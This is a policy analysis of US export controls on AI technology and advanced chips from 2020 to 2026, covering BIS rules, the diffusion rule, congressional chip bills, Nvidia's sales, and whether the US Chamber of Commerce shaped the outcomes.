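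The critics' stronger argument is that China intends to replace American suppliers anyway. The House staff cited Chinese plans that set market shares for domestic producers, and quoted the Chamber's own research on how Beijing used state power to change global markets. If American companies will eventually lose their sales to China, protecting those sales now achieves less. Business groups replied that sales made in the meantime still pay for research that keeps American companies ahead. Neither side could measure the effect well. Wolf believed that unilateral controls were already eliminating American jobs, but he had little data to share and said that BIS lacked the staff and money to evaluate most of its controls.

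Finally, they disagree about who must prove the case before BIS imposes a control. The House staff wanted officials to presume that any Chinese buyer would divert technology to military or surveillance uses, and said BIS should not have to prove a direct link to a military item. Coonen wanted the Defense Department to direct most controls on exports of emerging technologies to China and other hostile states. Business groups wanted the government to identify a specific threat first. The chip association had proposed requiring proof of a particular weapon. The law does not require that, but it does require agencies to find that a technology is "essential to the national security", which is hard to do for one they do not yet understand.

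## What the government did and where the Chamber stood, 2020 to 2026

BIS put its first new control on AI software into effect on 6 January 2020, almost a year after comments closed on the first notice. It covered programs specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of model often used to recognise images, to analyse satellite and aerial imagery. Under the rule in the Federal Register, a program also had to do all of the following:

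1. give the user a graphical interface for marking objects, such as vehicles or houses, as positive and negative examples;
2. make the positive examples uniform in scale, colour and rotation;
3. train the network on the examples to detect the object;
4. use the trained network to find the object in other images by matching its rotational pattern.

The control did not cover a program that did only three of these things, or software that looks for faults in circuit boards, even if that software used the same kind of network. Exporters needed a licence to send a program that met the whole description to any country except Canada.

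The control was about as narrow as business could have wanted, but no ally had the same control. BIS used an older procedure for items not yet on the Commerce Control List, under which a control lapses after a year unless BIS renews it. It invited comments only after the rule took effect. Cremean describes the existing controls on AI software as narrow and aimed only at niche, "closed-weight" systems, whose developers keep the trained parameters private.

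### Controls that allies had already agreed

In October 2020 BIS added six emerging technologies to the list, all of which the Wassenaar members had agreed to control the previous December:

- machine tools that combine 3D printing with computer-controlled cutting;
- software for designing the masks used in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced way of printing chips;
- know-how for finishing the wafers used in 5-nanometre chips;
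- forensic tools that get past a device's access controls and extract its data;
- software for analysing communications data obtained from telecoms companies;
- suborbital craft.

This came closest to what the Chamber and its allies wanted, because each entry was specific and other countries had accepted it. None of the entries was an AI method.

BIS twice asked the public to help define "emerging" and "foundational" technologies, but it never settled the definitions. In May 2022, in a proposal to control four marine toxins, it said it would drop the two labels and call all such technologies "section 1758 technologies". It said the two classes were hard to tell apart in any useful way. The chip association had wanted a strict legal test for each class. Without one, BIS kept more discretion, but companies still had the protection that mattered most in practice, a precise technical description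 of each controlled item. In August 2022 BIS controlled four more technologies that Wassenaar members had agreed to control: two materials for high-power electronics, software for designing a new type of transistor, and a combustion technique for engines.

### The turn to chips

BIS took a much larger step on 7 October 2022, when it restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. McAllister and Friedman (2022), lawyers at Holland & Knight, described the controls as unilateral. The rule took effect in phases that month, but BIS accepted comments until 12 December and later extended the deadline in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. Companies were therefore commenting on a rule that already bound them, whereas in 2018 BIS had consulted them before drafting one.

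Under the rule, a chip needed a licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and scored at least 4,800 for computing power. The data rate mattered because training a large model takes many chips working together. The score was trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 met both limits. Nvidia then sold China a version, the A800, with the same computing power but a data rate of 400 gigabytes per second. BIS dropped the data-rate test a year later, so the A800 needed a licence too. Because the limits were precise, Nvidia had known exactly what it could sell, as business groups wanted, but also how to get around the rule, as Coonen complained.

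BIS controlled the chips under its general ECRA powers rather than section 1758, and gave "regional stability" as the reason. The business groups' 2020 objection that section 1758 did not cover goods therefore gave chipmakers no protection.

The government's choice of target agreed with the Chamber's view that governments should control chokepoints rather than software and algorithms, but its decision to act before allies conflicted with the Chamber's position. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did so for some advanced lithography machines that September. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, attributes their restrictions partly to American pressure and says both governments tried to limit Chinese retaliation. It also states that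 neither government can control items that Wassenaar does not cover, which is too strong because the Dutch rule of 2023 was a national measure.

The sequence supports the critics' claim that allies may follow if the United States goes first. But the allies took most of a year, and they restricted machines rather than copying the whole American rule.

The Chamber's position on the chip controls is not established. Ten days after BIS issued them, the Chamber sent the Commerce Department its comments, *Artificial Intelligence Export Competitiveness* (2022). Asked what made AI hard to export, the Chamber called for "narrowly tailored" controls that the government would develop with industry, specify objectively and coordinate with like-minded countries, and that would not interfere with international technical standards. It did not mention the new chip rule in its answer, but discussed a plan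 to screen American investment abroad in sectors including AI.

The Chamber had opposed an earlier version of such screening. In a letter on the Bipartisan Innovation Act, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) called that version overly broad and urged Congress to press for implementation of ECRA and the 2018 investment law instead. By October it said it appreciated the administration's aim of screening only AI investments that affected national security. The Chamber thus supported using ECRA, at least when the alternative was new restrictions.

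### Reporting rules and the diffusion rule

In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have required companies building the most powerful AI models or computing clusters to report to it every quarter. The rule was not an export control, but BIS, which administers export controls, would have run it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for annual reports, confidential treatment and clearer instructions on points such as whether a company had to report the same cluster again each quarter.

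BIS had estimated that the reports would take a total of 5,000 hours a year for at most 15 companies. The Chamber took this to mean no more than 333 hours per company and said its members expected a heavier burden. But 333 hours is the average if all 15 companies report. If only five did, the average would be 1,000. The Chamber's stronger point was that a report would need contributions from engineers, safety testers, sales forecasters and lawyers. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, before BIS had made the rule final, so BIS never had to decide on the Chamber's request for annual reports.

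The government was already drafting a far broader export rule, which would limit how many advanced chips most countries could buy. On 20 December 2024 five technology associations wrote to the White House about the draft. Their letter, SIIA's *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024), was signed by the Software & Information Industry Association, TechNet, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, but not by the Chamber.

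The associations predicted that countries facing a cap would turn to Chinese suppliers. They doubted that anyone could enforce the caps, because an exporter would have to know what its foreign competitors had sold to the same country. They also objected to the lack of consultation. The administration had classed the rule as "not economically significant", although the threshold for significance was $200 million and the AI industry was worth many times that.

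The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule anyway, in the last week of the Biden administration. Its *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) announced controls on advanced chips and on the weights of some closed AI models, with new exceptions. The rule was unilateral and geographically broad, although it gave 18 close allies and partners easier access. It kept tight restrictions on China and other countries under US arms embargoes, and set caps for most of the remaining countries.

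In its *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025), the Semiconductor Industry Association said it was "deeply disappointed." The National Foreign Trade Council's *NFTC Calls for Regular Order in Export Control Rulemaking Process* objected to a "unilateral framework" developed outside normal procedures. After the change of administration, TechNet asked the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to review the rule.

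On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI diffusion rule, BIS began to withdraw it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule and promised a replacement. BIS said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with the many countries it placed in the second tier.

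The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on Section 232 Semiconductor Investigation* (2025), published the same day by coincidence, mainly opposed broad tariffs on chips but accepted "tailored export controls" as a complementary way to protect national security. The Chamber wanted these controls to be narrow, predictable, drafted with industry and "pursued multilaterally in concert with key allies". The filing did not mention the diffusion rule, and no separate Chamber statement on that rule has been found.

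### Selling the American stack

In October 2025 the Chamber restated its general position to the White House science office in its *Response to OSTP's Request for Information on Regulatory Reform for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It asked for controls "narrowly scoped" to legitimate security concerns, particularly in AI and robotics, and aligned with those of trusted trading partners. It also praised an order to update export rules so that American companies could sell civilian drones to foreign partners.

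By then the government was promoting AI exports as well as restricting them. Its American AI Exports Program aimed to sell friendly countries complete packages of chips, models and applications. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI Exports Program Comments* (2025), dated 11 December, supported the program and suggested criteria for certifying foreign companies as "trusted partners", including whether they followed export controls and security standards. The Chamber also wanted few or no requirements for American content, and wanted foreign companies with better contacts in the buyer's market to be able to take part.

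This gave allied coordination a commercial use, since alignment on export controls could qualify a foreign company to take part in an American sale. The Chamber stressed the need to keep AI technology from adversaries, but did not comment on President Trump's announcement three days earlier that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China. The government was to receive 25 per cent of the proceeds as a condition of the sales. The legal basis for charging exporters was uncertain enough for the Congressional Research Service (2026) to publish a note on export licence fees.

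### Chip bills in Congress

Congress had meanwhile begun to write its own controls. The GAIN AI Act of 2025 would have made chip companies give American buyers priority over customers in China and other countries of concern, but Congress left it out of the annual defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) had asked Congress to do so, arguing that the act would "indefinitely pause" legitimate sales that paid for research. In a letter, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI, 2025) called the act "overly broad" and said it would strain BIS's limited resources. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that White House officials, led at first by the AI adviser David Sacks, were also pressing lawmakers to drop it.

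In September, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) had sent Congress a long letter on the same defence bill, covering subjects from weapons procurement to housing. The letter did not mention the GAIN AI Act. Its only request about export controls was for protection against Russian court judgments that punish American companies for complying with those controls.

In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the bill. In March it approved the Chip Security Act. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), its chairman, Brian Mast, presented that bill as a measure against smuggling. The committee approved another group of bills in April. The administration was holding back on significant new curbs at the time, according to Bloomberg Law's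 *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026).

The third bill, the MATCH Act, deals with chipmaking equipment. Its committee text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), refers to advanced chips and the equipment and software needed to make them as "foundational technologies" in which the United States and its allies have an advantage. In 2020 business groups had described foundational technologies as mature and common, but the bill applies the term to some of the scarcest products in the world.

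In July lawmakers moved to add the three measures to the next defence bill, which Beijing denounced as a threat to global supply chains, as Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled his support for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described the terms at that point:

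| Bill | Main terms in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bars sales of chips of the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips; restricts remote use of chips by Chinese firms |
| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad |
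| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking tools, including those of the Dutch firm ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron; gives partner countries 150 days to align their controls |

The MATCH Act is aimed at common controls, which the Chamber also wants, but it sets allies a deadline. CSIS called the idea "politically ambitious and operationally ambiguous", since allied governments find quiet diplomacy easier than visibly obeying an American law. At the April committee session, TechNet used nearly the same language as the Chamber, asking for controls that were "targeted, effective, and aligned with our allies", and said that some of the bills did not meet that standard. The Chamber's position on the three bills is not established. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) wrote to the House about the defence bill in June, before lawmakers moved to add the chip measures, and addressed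 only repair rights and share buybacks.

BIS was tightening its rules too. By August it had clarified when companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries needed licences for chips anywhere in the world. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House China committee, thanked BIS but also asked it to confirm that a separate rule requiring checks by chip manufacturers remained in force (Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026). On 19 November a further rule took effect. It requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, and the law firm Morrison Foerster described it that month as aimed at remote access. BIS had listed "AI cloud technologies" in its 2018 notice, and this rule, eight years later, controls them through the chips they run on.

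### What happened to sales and research

Business groups had warned that lost sales would mean less research. In the best-known forecast, the Boston Consulting Group projected in March 2020 that within three to five years American chip companies would lose 16 per cent of their revenue and 8 percentage points of world market share if the restrictions of the time continued, or 37 per cent and 18 points if the United States banned all sales to Chinese customers.

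Nothing like this happened to the industry as a whole. The American share was about 48 per cent in 2018 and, by the chip association's count, about 50 per cent in 2023. The company most exposed to the AI chip controls grew extraordinarily fast, as Nvidia's annual reports show:

| | Year to January 2023 | Year to January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $27.0 billion | $130.5 billion |
| Revenue from China, including Hong Kong | $5.8 billion | $17.1 billion |
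| Research and development | $7.3 billion | $12.9 billion |

These figures do not show that the controls were harmless, since Nvidia might have earned even more without them. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 rule, and demand for AI chips soared. For much of the next two years Nvidia could not make enough of them, so a chip it could not sell in China usually had another buyer. The controls also allowed Nvidia to sell weaker chips to China, whereas the 37 per cent forecast assumed a complete ban.

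The losses became easier to see when the government restricted a product at short notice. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to meet the earlier limits, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use. By December 2026, according to Faisal, Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under licence and was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, though less advanced chips had still brought in $2.4 billion there the previous quarter.

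Nvidia's accounts also weaken the assumption that research spending changes in proportion to sales. Its research budget grew by about three quarters while revenue almost quintupled, so research fell from 27 per cent of revenue to 10 per cent. A company growing that fast can lose some sales without cutting research. A smaller firm, or an equipment maker that depends more on China, might not be able to.

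### Did the Chamber change the outcome?

Several outcomes match what the Chamber wanted. BIS barely controlled AI software, took most of its section 1758 controls from Wassenaar, concentrated on hardware and withdrew the diffusion rule. But each of these outcomes has at least one good explanation other than the Chamber's influence.

Cremean argues that agencies declined to impose substantial software controls because many of them would not work. Matheny had given BIS much the same advice, and many other groups had also asked for narrow controls. The House staff's explanation was that BIS was too close to exporters in general. That leaves room for some business influence but does not single out the Chamber. Wassenaar members were already negotiating technical updates to their controls every year.

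The turn to hardware has a more direct link to the research center that Matheny directed. In 2021 Matheny joined the White House to work on technology and national security, and Tarun Chhabra, another former member of the center, led technology policy at the National Security Council. People who had studied chipmaking equipment as a chokepoint were therefore inside the government that made it one, though this does not prove that they designed the October 2022 rule, which also restricted AI chips, a step Matheny had advised against in 2019. If the Chamber's influence had been decisive, BIS would presumably have waited for Japan and the Netherlands.

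BIS dropped the diffusion rule after a change of president and objections from at least six other associations. Its stated reasons, that the rule burdened companies and offended friendly countries, resembled those objections and the Chamber's general views. Because so many groups held similar views, the resemblance is weak evidence that any one of them influenced the decision. The defeat of the GAIN AI Act is easier to trace. At a hearing in December 2026, Senator Jim Banks, who championed the act, told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it. The White House also sided with Nvidia.

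No known official statement credits the Chamber with any of these decisions. The clearest response to a request the Chamber signed was a much smaller step. After the Chamber and others asked for more time to comment on the first notice, BIS extended the deadline by about three weeks.
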